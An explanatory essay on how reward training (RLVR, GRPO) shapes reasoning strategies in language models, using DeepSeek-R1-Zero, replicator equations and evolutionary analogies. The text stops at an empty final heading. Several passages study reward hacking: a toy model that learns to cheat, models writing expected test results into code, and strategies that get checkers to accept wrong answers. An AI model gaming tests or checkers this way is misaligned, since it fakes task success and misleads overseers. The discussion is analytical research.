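# Whether reasoning strategies emerge in language models because they raise reward, and what a training objective tells us about capabilities

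## How language models are trained and scored

Reasoning strategies are recurring methods that appear in the text a language model writes while working out an answer, such as checking a result or going back when an approach fails. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero whose answers contained more of these strategies as training went on, although the training rewarded only a correct final answer and a prescribed layout. One explanation is that strategies that lead to more correct answers become more common because correct answers earn reward. Some people go further and conclude that the quantity a model is trained to improve does not limit what the model can do. Judging either claim requires knowing which text is scored during training and what the model could already do when the scoring began.

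### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words, word fragments and punctuation marks from a fixed list, often of about 100,000 entries. Given the tokens so far, the model computes the probability of each token on the list coming next. To produce text, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again. Because the draw is random, the same question can get different answers.

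The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, adjustable numbers that run from millions to more than a trillion. Training changes the parameters so that a chosen quantity, the training objective, improves. The standard objective for text prediction, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, define it, is to make the actual next token as probable as possible at every position. Researchers usually write it as a loss, a quantity to push down. The loss is minus the average log probability of the actual next token:

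loss = −(1/N) × [log P(token 1) + … + log P(token N)]

Each P is the probability the model gave a token after seeing all the tokens before it. If a model gave the actual next three tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, its loss on them is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3, or about 1.39.

Every token carries the same weight in this average, so this kind of training reinforces each token equally, whatever its quality, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) point out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*. The digit that settles a calculation counts no more than the comma after it, and a false statement in the training text has as much influence as a true one. During training, the model also predicts each token from the real text before it, never from its own earlier guesses, a practice that van Duijn and colleagues call teacher forcing. A wrong guess at one position therefore has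 no effect on the next. When the model later writes on its own, an early mistake stays in the text it uses to predict every later token.

### From raw text to reward

Developers train a model in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. OLMo 2 1B, a small model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its whole training recipe is public. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) re-ran every stage after the first in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*.

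Pretraining starts with random parameters and applies the prediction loss to a very large body of text, mostly web pages. OLMo 2 1B, for example, was pretrained on 4 trillion tokens. The loss measures how well the model predicts this text one token at a time, but not whether a statement is true or whether the model could complete a solution unaided.

Mid-training uses the same loss as pretraining but different data. Developers lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter change, and switch to selected text. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, code and question-and-answer text among the usual ingredients, and describes a trend towards including chains of thought, which are texts that work through a problem step by step. The amount of data varies widely. OLMo 2 1B had 50 billion tokens of mid-training, a little over 1%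 of its pretraining, while Alibaba's Qwen3 models trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text and then on 5 trillion with extra science, code and reasoning. Researchers still call the result a base model because it has had no training with rewards, although it may have trained on many worked solutions.

Developers next fine-tune the model on example solutions. They collect questions with responses written by people or stronger models, and apply the prediction loss to the responses. The loss depends on how closely the model's predictions match the example, token by token, so the model gets no credit for a different correct solution and is trained to reproduce any errors in the example. Many developers then add preference tuning, which trains the model on pairs of responses to favour the one that a person or another model preferred. OLMo 2 1B went through both stages.

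In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it writes itself. A person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more probable. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program scores answers by comparing the final answer with a known one or by running code against tests. OLMo 2 1B had two RLVR stages, one on mathematics and instruction-following and one on mathematics alone. Some developers skip the example solutions and apply RLVR directly to a base model, which researchers call zero-RL. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way. The reward depends on the final answer and sometimes on the layout. The reasoning before the final answer can run to thousands of tokens and is not scored separately.

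### RLVR on one question

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) states the objective of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A verifier gives a reward of 1 if the model's final answer is exactly correct and 0 otherwise. For example, if the question is 17 × 24, the answer 408 earns 1 and any other answer earns 0. Training tries to raise the average reward over all questions and over the model's own answers to them. A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced.

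1. The model answers the question several times. Take eight answers here; DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 16 per question, and Shao and colleagues used 64.
2. A program compares each final answer with 408. Say two match and six do not, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage for each answer: its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58.
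4. The algorithm changes the parameters so as to raise the probability of every token in the two correct answers and lower the probability of every token in the six wrong ones, with the advantage as the multiplier.

Every token in an answer gets the same score, whether or not its step is correct. Suppose one of the correct answers first writes 17 × 4 = 58, then recomputes it as 68 and arrives at 408. The tokens in the mistake get the same +1.73 as the tokens in the correction. If a wrong answer starts with the correct step 17 × 20 = 340 and makes a mistake later, that first step gets −0.58, like the rest of the answer.

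The method still works because it compares many answers. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so an opening that all eight answers share gets two large pushes up from the correct answers and six smaller pushes down from the wrong ones, which cancel if the answers are equally long. A step that appears more often in correct answers than in wrong ones gets a net push up, whether or not it helped produce the correct answers.

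The full formula also includes a clipping rule, which limits how far one update can move a token's probability, and a penalty that keeps the model near a reference version of itself. The original formula divides each answer's contribution by its length, which introduces a bias that some later versions remove. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers of Olmo 3 discard such groups. They also leave out the division by the standard deviation, because it inflates the advantages on very easy or very hard questions.

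Scoring only the outcome is one option. Shao and colleagues also tried process supervision, in which a separate trained model scores each step of the reasoning and a token's advantage depends on the scores from its own step onwards. DeepSeek decided against using trained scoring models for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because its researchers had found them open to reward hacking, where a model learns to get high scores without doing the task well.

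### One attempt or many

A model's answers vary from one sample to the next, so its score depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@1, or ordinary accuracy, is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in a test. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an early programming model from OpenAI, solved 28.8% of the paper's test problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

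Simple arithmetic explains such jumps. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 1% and k = 256, all attempts fail with probability 0.99^256, or about 8%, so a problem that the model gets right once in a hundred tries counts as solved about 92% of the time.

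Pass@1 and pass@256 can rank models in opposite orders. A model with a 1% chance of solving each problem in a test scores 1% at pass@1 and about 92% at pass@256. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest scores 50% on both.

Nobody knows p exactly, so Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by drawing n answers to a problem, at least as many as k, and counting the c correct ones. The estimate is

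pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible batches of k answers that contain no correct one. If 50 of 200 answers are correct, the estimate for pass@10 is about 0.95. Putting the observed success rate straight into 1 − (1 − p)^k looks easier but gives results that are too low on average. The sampling temperature, which controls how random the draws are, matters as well. For one of their models the best setting was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100, because variety helps when one success among many is enough.

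A high pass@k is of practical use only to someone who can pick out the correct answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), who call pass@k "coverage", raised the share of real software issues that a model could fix from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, in a setting where tests could identify the working fixes. Yue and colleagues instead use pass@k to estimate which problems a model can solve at all. They acknowledge that in mathematics faulty reasoning sometimes produces the right number, and this becomes more likely with more attempts. With an astronomically large k, even random tokens would produce a correct solution, so a pass@k score means little unless k is reported.

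### Objective, data, starting model and algorithm

A language model's abilities may not come only from the objective of its last training stage. Shao and colleagues divide a training method into three components: the source of the data, the reward function, and the algorithm that turns data and reward into parameter changes. The starting model is a fourth influence, and each of the four can change while the others stay fixed.

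Their own experiments varied only the training data. They trained copies of one 1.3-billion-parameter model on different collections of mathematical text, each for 150 billion tokens with the same prediction loss and settings. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems, the copy trained mostly on research papers scored 2.7%, slightly below the 2.9% the original model scored before this training. The copy trained on a large collection of mathematical web pages scored 23.8%. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), mid-training on question-and-response pairs produced a larger gain on the same test, from 35.3% to 83.3%, with no change of architecture or optimizer. However, the two scores come from different test formats, and the loss was changed to cover only the responses.

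To see the effect of the starting model, Shao and colleagues trained one copy of a model on 400 billion tokens of general text and another on 400 billion tokens of code, then trained both on the same 150 billion tokens of mathematics. The copy trained first on code scored 21.9% on GSM8K, and the other scored 19.1%. The final stage was the same for both copies, so it cannot account for this modest gap.

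Developers can also change the objective. While training DeepSeek-R1, the successor to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, because the earlier model had mixed English and Chinese. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. It also made part of the reward depend directly on the text of the reasoning.

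The training algorithm also affects how the parameters change, even when the question, the checker and the rewards are the same. In the earlier example of eight answers to 17 × 24, rejection sampling fine-tuning, a simpler method than GRPO, would train the model on the two correct answers and ignore the six wrong ones. GRPO also makes the wrong ones less likely.

In RLVR, the data and the starting model are hard to separate because developers supply the questions but the model writes the answers it trains on. Training neither reinforces nor discourages a strategy that never appears in those answers, and how often a strategy appears at the start depends on the earlier stages of training.

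## The argument that rewarding answers produces unrewarded strategies

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example of unrewarded strategies is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The company applied zero-RL to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), the Nature version of the company's paper, explains that the team skipped example solutions because it expected human-written ones to limit the methods the model would try. It adds that such solutions tend to leave out reflection and checking.

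The model received equally weighted rewards for a correct result and for the prescribed layout, which required it to put its reasoning between a pair of tags. The team prompted the model to think the problem through and then give the answer. They left out any advice to check results, go back or try another method, because they wanted to see what the model would do without it. The model therefore had to write out some reasoning, but neither the prompt nor the reward favoured any particular way of reasoning.

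Training ran for 10,400 steps. At each step the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, which comes to about 5.3 million answers in all. DeepSeek tracked accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The average accuracy of a single answer (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of 16 answers gave 86.7%. On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in the MATH test, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

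The answers also grew longer throughout training. Guo and colleagues attribute this entirely to the model's own adaptation. But at step 8,200 DeepSeek raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

To track the reasoning itself, three experts listed ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "but". The count of these words rose five- to seven-fold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. These figures count words that often introduce a re-check, not the re-checks themselves. "But" appears in many sentences that check nothing, and longer answers can contain more of any word. The spikes in "wait" also occurred around the time the maximum length changed, so reward may not be the only cause.

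Guo and colleagues reprint part of one answer as an "aha moment". The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares the equation twice, gets a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then starts again from the original equation. The excerpt shows the model interrupting itself, but it is weak evidence that interrupting helps, because the polynomial was correct, the new attempt begins with the same squaring, and the excerpt ends before the answer.

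DeepSeek says it did not teach the model how to solve problems: "we simply provide it with the right incentives". An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* gives more credit to the base model, which had seen a great deal of written-out reasoning and could therefore produce plausible solutions. According to the appendix, reinforcement learning then identified the good solutions and made them more likely.

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, applied the same idea to the whole field in December 2025. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) argued that developers would have struggled to teach these strategies with earlier methods because nobody knows what the best chain of thought looks like for a language model. Instead, he wrote, the model "has to find what works for it, via the optimization against rewards".

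### The four premises

DeepSeek and Karpathy both rely on an argument with four premises:

1. Training scores the outcome of an answer and not the reasoning that leads to it.
2. Some reasoning strategies make a good outcome more likely.
3. The model sometimes uses these strategies during training.
4. Training makes whatever accompanies higher reward more frequent.

If all four premises are true, helpful strategies should become more common even though nobody rewards them directly. Any of the premises could be false for a particular model or strategy.

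Researchers can test the premise that training scores only outcomes by replacing the reasoning in an answer, keeping the final result and layout, and rerunning the scoring program. If the reward changes, the premise is false. The premise holds for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, although an answer that hits the maximum length before reaching a result cannot be marked correct, which puts very long methods at a disadvantage. The premise is false for DeepSeek-R1, which was also rewarded for keeping its reasoning in one language.

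If researchers prevented a model from using a strategy and its accuracy stayed the same, that would be evidence against the claim that the strategy helps. Comparing answers where the model chose to use the strategy with answers where it didn't can mislead, because the model may use it more on hard questions. Suppose checking raises accuracy from 90% to 95% on an easy question and from 20% to 30% on a hard one. The model answers each question 100 times, and checks 20 of its answers to the easy question and 80 of its answers to the hard one. On average, 43 of the 100 checked answers and 76 of the 100 unchecked answers will be correct, so checking looks harmful although it helps on both questions. GRPO avoids this mistake because it compares an answer only with other answers to the same question.

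Showing that a model never uses a strategy is harder, because rare behaviour is easy to miss. If a strategy appears in one answer in 10,000, a researcher who samples 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing it. At the same rate, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers would contain about 530 examples. A strategy that is absent at the start can also appear later, once training has changed the model in other ways.

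The premise that training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent follows almost directly from how GRPO compares answers. A counterexample would be a strategy that is associated with higher reward among answers to the same question but still becomes rarer. This could happen because each parameter change affects many behaviours at once, or because of the penalty that keeps the model near its reference version. Researchers can also run a control that assigns rewards at random. If a strategy still spreads, its usefulness cannot be the reason in that run.

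The conclusion is only a tendency. The premises do not determine how fast a strategy will spread or guarantee that a model will find every useful one. We also can't infer that a strategy raises reward because it is common. It may have become common without raising reward, since training strengthens everything that accompanies reward, whether or not it helped.

### Three meanings of "absent from the training signal"

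People who say that a strategy was absent from the training signal may mean that no part of the reward depended on it, which researchers would have to establish by reading the reward code. Or they may mean that the training data contained no examples of it, which would require searching the training text, or that the starting model never produced it, which would require sampling that model.

Although the reward did not include DeepSeek-R1-Zero's strategies, its base model's training data contained examples of them. The base model had trained on web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that this exposed it to a large volume of worked reasoning. DeepSeek did not deliberately add machine-written text, but it found that some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, and the base model may have learned from these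 indirectly.

The strategies were probably also present in the starting model's outputs. The count of reflective words rose five- to seven-fold, so the model was already using at least some of them. Later studies found actual re-checking in the answers of several base models. "Wait" comes closest to being new, but the model may have started using the word for something it already did.

OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment is a purer case. The researchers trained teams of agents in a small virtual world with movable boxes and ramps. The agents started with random parameters and had no human games to imitate. At each moment, hiders gained a point if all of them were out of sight and lost one if a seeker could see any of them. Seekers received the opposite score. Agents also lost points for leaving the play area, but earned none for using objects.

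Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades with ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps in place before the seekers could move. Later the seekers learned to stand on a box and ride it to the shelter, which the researchers had not expected.

The reward in this experiment did not include tool use, and the agents had no human data to learn it from. At first they moved at random, which sometimes pushed a box to where it blocked a seeker's view, and training could build on such accidents. Each team's progress also changed which strategies earned points for the other.

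A language model that started out choosing tokens at random would learn almost nothing from rewards for correct answers. If it chose uniformly from 100,000 tokens, the probability of writing any particular ten-token sentence would be 1 in 10^50, so it would almost never give a correct answer for GRPO to reward. Pretraining solves this problem. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was already getting 15.6% of the AIME problems right when reward training began. Hide-and-seek shows that reward can produce strategies without any examples, but DeepSeek-R1-Zero had been trained on many examples before it received its first reward.

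### What "because" means

The claim that a strategy spread because it raised reward is a causal claim. Philosophers of biology use two terms to separate such claims from claims about correlation. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, explains that there is "selection of" a trait when individuals with the trait have higher average fitness than those without it, and "selection for" a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

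*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes a child's toy that Sober uses to illustrate the difference. The toy has four stacked platforms, with wide holes in the top one and narrow holes in the bottom one. It contains balls of several sizes, and the smallest happen to be green. When a child shakes the toy, only the small green balls reach the bottom. There is selection of both small balls and green balls, but selection for smallness only, because the holes sort the balls by size, not colour.

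In reward training, there is selection of a strategy when answers that contain it earn more on average than other answers to the same question, and selection for the strategy when using it causes the higher reward. The earlier answer to 17 × 24 first gave 17 × 4 as 58 and then recomputed it as 68. If the model writes "wait" before corrections like this, training will make both the word and the correction more frequent. The correction led to the right answer, but the word may have contributed nothing. Similarly, in genetic hitchhiking, a neutral or harmful gene can spread because it lies close to a useful one on the chromosome.

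Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued in a 2010 book that selection cannot be for one trait and not another if the two always occur together. Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, agrees that both traits would spread, but maintains that there is still a fact about which one causes the success, and that experiments can reveal it. Hearts, for example, pump blood and make a thumping noise. If biologists could stop each of these without stopping the other, they could see which change affected survival. Geneticists do something similar when they disable one of two linked genes, then the other, then both.

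Researchers can do the same with a language model. They can delete "wait" and keep the recalculation, or keep the word and prevent the recalculation, and then compare accuracy. Models are convenient for this because researchers can rerun a model from the same point in an answer as many times as they like.

Luque objects that the toy makes selection look like a filter, when selection can also work without removing anything. In his simulation, every blue ball makes two copies each generation and every red ball makes one. The simulation starts with one ball of each color and has 243 blue balls and 32 red ones by the sixth generation, although none has disappeared. GRPO resembles the simulation more than the toy in this respect, because it changes how likely different answers are, and the model then writes its next answers with the new probabilities.

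Biologists and philosophers have long disagreed about whether selection explains how a trait arose or only how common it is. The botanist Hugo de Vries wrote in 1904 that natural selection "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest", and Luque places Sober in the same tradition. On this view, reward may explain why re-checks became common in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's answers, but pretraining explains why the model wrote any at all.

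Repeated selection can make a very rare combination of strategies common. If two strategies each appear in 1% of answers, independently, then one answer in 10,000 contains both. If training raises each to 50% and they remain independent, one answer in four contains both.

A strategy may also be useful without having arisen or spread because it was useful. Gould and Lewontin (1979), in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm*, make this point about biology with an example from architecture. Spandrels are the tapering triangular spaces that inevitably form where a dome rests on rounded arches. In St Mark's Cathedral in Venice, artists filled these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the spaces were made to hold them.

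The mixing of English and Chinese in DeepSeek's models might be a by-product of this kind. DeepSeek studied it by using reinforcement learning to train a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. Without a reward for keeping to one language, the model increasingly mixed languages as training continued. With the reward, it kept to one language, its mathematics scores stayed about the same and its coding scores fell slightly. The small drop in coding is only weak evidence that mixing spread because it helps the model reason. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests instead that the base model mixed languages because most of its training text was in Chinese and English, which would explain where the mixing came from but not why it increased.

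Gould and Lewontin also complain that biologists accept plausible-sounding evolutionary explanations too easily. In one study they discuss, the biologist Barash placed a stuffed male near two mountain bluebird nests while the resident males were away, once before there were eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were less aggressive each time. Barash concluded that males respond most strongly to rivals when another male could still father the chicks. But the birds might have recognised the dummy, and Barash could have tested this by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs had appeared. Another team repeated the study with a related species, did not find the pattern, and proposed a new evolutionary explanation for the difference.

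Explanations based on reward can go wrong in the same way. If researchers assume that any strategy that became common must help and any that stayed rare must be useless, no result can count against their argument. They need evidence that a strategy helps that is independent of how often the model uses it.

### Raising reward and wanting reward

Even if a strategy did spread because it raised reward, the model need not want reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that agents trained with deep reinforcement learning will not come to value the reward signal above all and for its own sake. He writes that "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". For example, if developers reward an agent for picking up trash, training strengthens the routines that led to the reward, such as recognising trash, going towards it and putting it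 away. The agent can carry out these routines without any idea of reward.

This fits how RLVR works, because the model's input does not normally include its reward. The model can learn to recompute 17 × 4 because recomputing led to more correct answers in the past, without aiming to earn reward.

The difference would matter if a model had to choose between completing the task and getting the reward. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses the reward in that situation. The four premises do not determine which a model would choose.

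Critics reply that training on reward can also produce a system that pursues reward. They give the example of an agent that chooses between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. The same training algorithm can produce two kinds of network for this task. A simple network that receives no information about past rewards may learn to pull the left lever, and it will keep doing so after the experimenter moves the reward to the right one. A network that receives its recent rewards as input can learn to switch levers after a few failures. When the reward moves, this network adjusts without further training, so it behaves as if reward were its goal.

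Language models complicate the question further because they are trained on text about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reward training begins. Their reasoning may therefore refer to reward, and reward training can strengthen this reasoning like anything else that accompanies success. Turner accepts this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, although he still does not expect ordinary training to produce it spontaneously.

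He also distinguishes reward-seeking from cases in which a model passes software tests by writing the expected results directly into its code. The model has found an unintended way to earn reward, but its behaviour does not reveal its motive. It might want reward, want to pass the tests, or be repeating a method that training has strengthened.

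## How reward changes the frequency of a strategy

### A model with one strategy

Suppose a model re-checks its result in some of its answers. Let p be the share of answers that contain a re-check, S1 the average reward of those answers, and S0 the average reward of the others. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, S1 and S0 are success rates. The average reward over all answers is

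R = p × S1 + (1 − p) × S0

A parameter can take any value, but p must stay between 0 and 1, so mathematicians work with the log-odds, z = log(p / (1 − p)), which can also take any value. The log-odds are 0 when p is 50%, about −4.6 when p is 1%, and about −13.8 when p is one in a million.

The simplest training rule, a plain gradient step, changes z in proportion to how much a small increase in z would raise R. A small increase in z raises p by p(1 − p) times as much, and raising p replaces answers worth S0 with answers worth S1. Each step therefore changes z by

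step size × p(1 − p) × (S1 − S0)

When a strategy is rare, p(1 − p) is close to zero and z hardly moves. A natural-gradient step removes this factor. It measures the size of a step by how much the model's answers change, and not by how much the parameter changes, so it moves z further where z has little effect on the answers. Formally, it divides the plain gradient by the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the probabilities respond to z and here equals p(1 − p). Each step then changes z by

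step size × (S1 − S0)

If the steps are small, p itself changes by step size × p × (S1 − R). Biologists call this the replicator equation, where p is the share of a population with some trait and S1 − R is how far its carriers' fitness exceeds the average. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the same rule from natural gradients. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives it by penalising each update for moving far from the model's current probabilities.

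After t natural-gradient steps, the log-odds equal their starting value plus t × step size × (S1 − S0). How common a strategy becomes therefore depends on how common it was at the start, how much it helps and how long training lasts.

### Why rare strategies grow slowly

Take S1 = 0.6, S0 = 0.4 and a step size of 1. Under the natural gradient, z rises by 0.2 per step, so a strategy goes from 1% to 50% in 4.6 / 0.2, or about 23 steps. Under the plain gradient, the first step raises z by only about 0.002. If N is the starting odds against the strategy, which is 99 when p is 1%, the time to reach 50% is approximately

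(N − 1/N + 2 log N) / (S1 − S0)

For N = 99 this gives 541 steps. Because of the N in the formula, a strategy that starts ten times rarer takes about ten times as long, whereas under the natural gradient it takes only about 12 more steps.

| Starting frequency | Steps to 50%, natural gradient | Steps to 50%, plain gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 66 |
| 1% | 23 | 541 |
| 0.1% | 35 | 5,064 |
| One in a million | 69 | 5 million |

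GRPO takes plain gradient steps but divides each reward by the standard deviation of rewards in its group. In this example the standard deviation is about 0.49 throughout, so the division roughly halves the number of steps, from 541 to 266. The division helps more when success is rare. Suppose a strategy always succeeds, every other answer fails, and the strategy starts at 1%. It would reach 50% in about 108 steps without the division and about 20 with it, according to the equation Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO. Their equation also predicts that a model learns fastest from questions it gets right about half the time.

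These step counts do not transfer to real training runs, because a language model has no single parameter for re-checking. An update that makes re-checking more likely on one question usually affects other questions too. The two rules do show that the growth of a rare strategy depends strongly on how training measures a step.

Both rules also assume exact average rewards, but training can only estimate them from sampled answers. If one answer in a million uses the strategy, a batch of 8,192 answers contains it about once in 122 steps, so most steps have no example to reinforce. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million training answers would include about five examples. With S1 = 0.6, two of those five would be wrong on average, and each wrong answer would lead training to make the strategy less likely.

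Rad and colleagues compare this sampling error to genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of answers per question, so quadrupling the number of answers halves it.

If p is exactly zero, neither rule can raise it. Critics of selection arguments similarly point out that a wolf with a sniper rifle would have an enormous advantage, but no series of mutations leads to one. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a strategy may be extremely rare but is not strictly impossible. The one-strategy model also leaves out a common way for a rare strategy to become more likely, which is to share steps with frequent strategies that training reinforces.

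Errors by the program that checks answers also slow a strategy's growth. Rad and colleagues measure a checker's quality by J, the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones has a J of 0.5. Checking errors multiply the gap between S1 and S0 by J, so with this checker the 23 steps in the example become 46. If J is negative, training favours wrong answers. The researchers added artificial checking errors while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. This analysis assumes that the errors are unrelated to the strategy. A strategy that gets the checker to accept wrong answers has a high S1 even if it produces no extra correct answers.

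### Equally good strategies and early leads

Final-answer rewards often give several strategies the same score, and then the starting frequencies matter most. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues, 2026) extends the plain-gradient rule to any number of strategies. Each strategy has its own parameter, which changes in proportion to the strategy's frequency times its reward advantage over the average. The paper proves that, given enough time, every strategy that scores below the best one disappears, and that if two strategies tie for best, the more common one's lead keeps growing.

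Suppose two equally good strategies start at 20% and 10%, and a worse one makes up the remaining 70%. By the time the worse one has fallen to 1%, the two good ones are at about 92% and 7%. The first has gone from twice as common as the second to 14 times as common, because the more common strategy gets a larger update at each step, which makes it more common still. Under the natural gradient, the ratio would stay at two to one. Rad and colleagues find the same pattern in their equations for GRPO, where the correct method that starts out most common displaces other correct methods.

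A strategy that starts out more common can prevail for a time over one that earns more reward. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* considers a model that can solve 80% of its tasks honestly but could get full reward on all of them by cheating. If cheating and honest work start out equally common, the model learns to cheat. If cheating starts out much rarer, the model first learns to work honestly and switches to cheating only after much longer training. When Geodesic simulated training with small samples, runs from the same starting point ended with different strategies, depending on which strategies happened to be sampled in the first few steps.

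Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several choices tie for best, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly change which one is optimal. A small penalty for length, for example, would make the shortest of several equally accurate methods the best. But training may take a long time to reach the new optimum. With a reward gap of 0.001, the natural-gradient rule needs about 4,600 steps to raise a strategy's frequency from 50% to 99%.

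### Why correlation with reward is enough

A behaviour can become more common without helping. Suppose half of a model's answers are careful and half are careless, and the word "wait" has no effect on whether an answer is correct. Careful answers are correct 70% of the time and contain "wait" 80% of the time. Careless answers are correct 30% of the time and contain "wait" 10% of the time.

"Wait" appears in 45% of all answers. About 65.6% of the answers that contain it are correct, or (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3) / 0.45, compared with about 37.3% of the answers without it. Anyone who compared the two groups would think the word raises accuracy by 28 percentage points.

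Reward training makes careful answers more common because they score 0.4 higher. As their share grows, the frequency of the word "wait" rises from 45% towards 80%. It levels off there because careful answers score no higher with the word than without it, so the updates for and against the word cancel on average. Sober, writing about biology, calls this selection of a trait, as distinct from selection for it.

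The apparent benefit of "wait" also shrinks during training. Once 95% of answers are careful, those with the word are right 70% of the time and those without it 62%. A researcher might therefore conclude that the word matters a great deal if they looked only at the starting model, or hardly at all if they looked only at the trained one.

Even a slightly harmful behaviour can spread this way for a while. Suppose "wait" lowers the accuracy of careful answers by two percentage points, perhaps because it uses up some of the maximum length. Under the natural-gradient rule, careful answers rise from 50% to 95% in about 7 steps, and "wait" becomes more common with them. The share of careful answers that contain "wait" then takes about 69 steps to fall from 80% to 50%. If training stops before that, the word remains common even though it lowers accuracy.

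GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference version of the model can change this outcome. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyzes the case where each round of training finds the best possible trade-off between reward and this penalty. Each round then multiplies the reference model's probability of every correct answer by the same factor, so the mix of strategies among correct answers never changes. In the example, 70% of the correct answers are careful at the start, so even at 100% accuracy, only 70% of all answers would be careful and 59% would contain "wait".

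The two calculations differ because in the second, training can adjust each answer separately, including careless answers that happen to be right. On a new question, a model can apply a careful strategy, but it can't predict which careless answers will be right. How much training favours the careful strategy over correct but careless answers therefore depends on whether the model learns a general habit or particular answers.

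### Tests on language models

To watch selection happen in a language model, Barzdukas and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on multiple-choice answers from two invented characters. Alice answers correctly when a question has the label A and refuses when it has the label B, and Bob does the opposite. The questions are otherwise identical. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

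The researchers then trained the model with GRPO on questions with the label A only and rewarded correct answers, whichever name the model gave. It soon answered almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on label A and fell from 40% to zero on label B. A model with 27 billion parameters did the same, with accuracy rising from 46% to 92% on one label and falling from 44% to zero on the other. The questions were the same under both labels, so the model still had the knowledge it needed for label B, but it had stopped answering as the character who used that knowledge there. The pattern also appeared when the two characters had no names and one reasoned in English and the other in Chinese.

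The fine-tuning made the two characters sharply distinct, but strategies in ordinary models overlap much more. In *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Chen, Li and Zou took the strategies from the models' own answers. They sorted solutions to number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems into patterns, such as checking after every step or only at the end. To measure how well a pattern worked, they gave a model the beginning of an answer that followed that pattern and let it finish.

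Reward training shifted the models towards the patterns with the highest success rates. The success rate of each pattern often changed little, most clearly in the number puzzles. The simple model with fixed S1 and S0 describes those puzzles reasonably well, and most of the improvement on them came from choosing better patterns more often. On other tasks, the models also got better at carrying out the patterns they chose.

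### General motives and local habits

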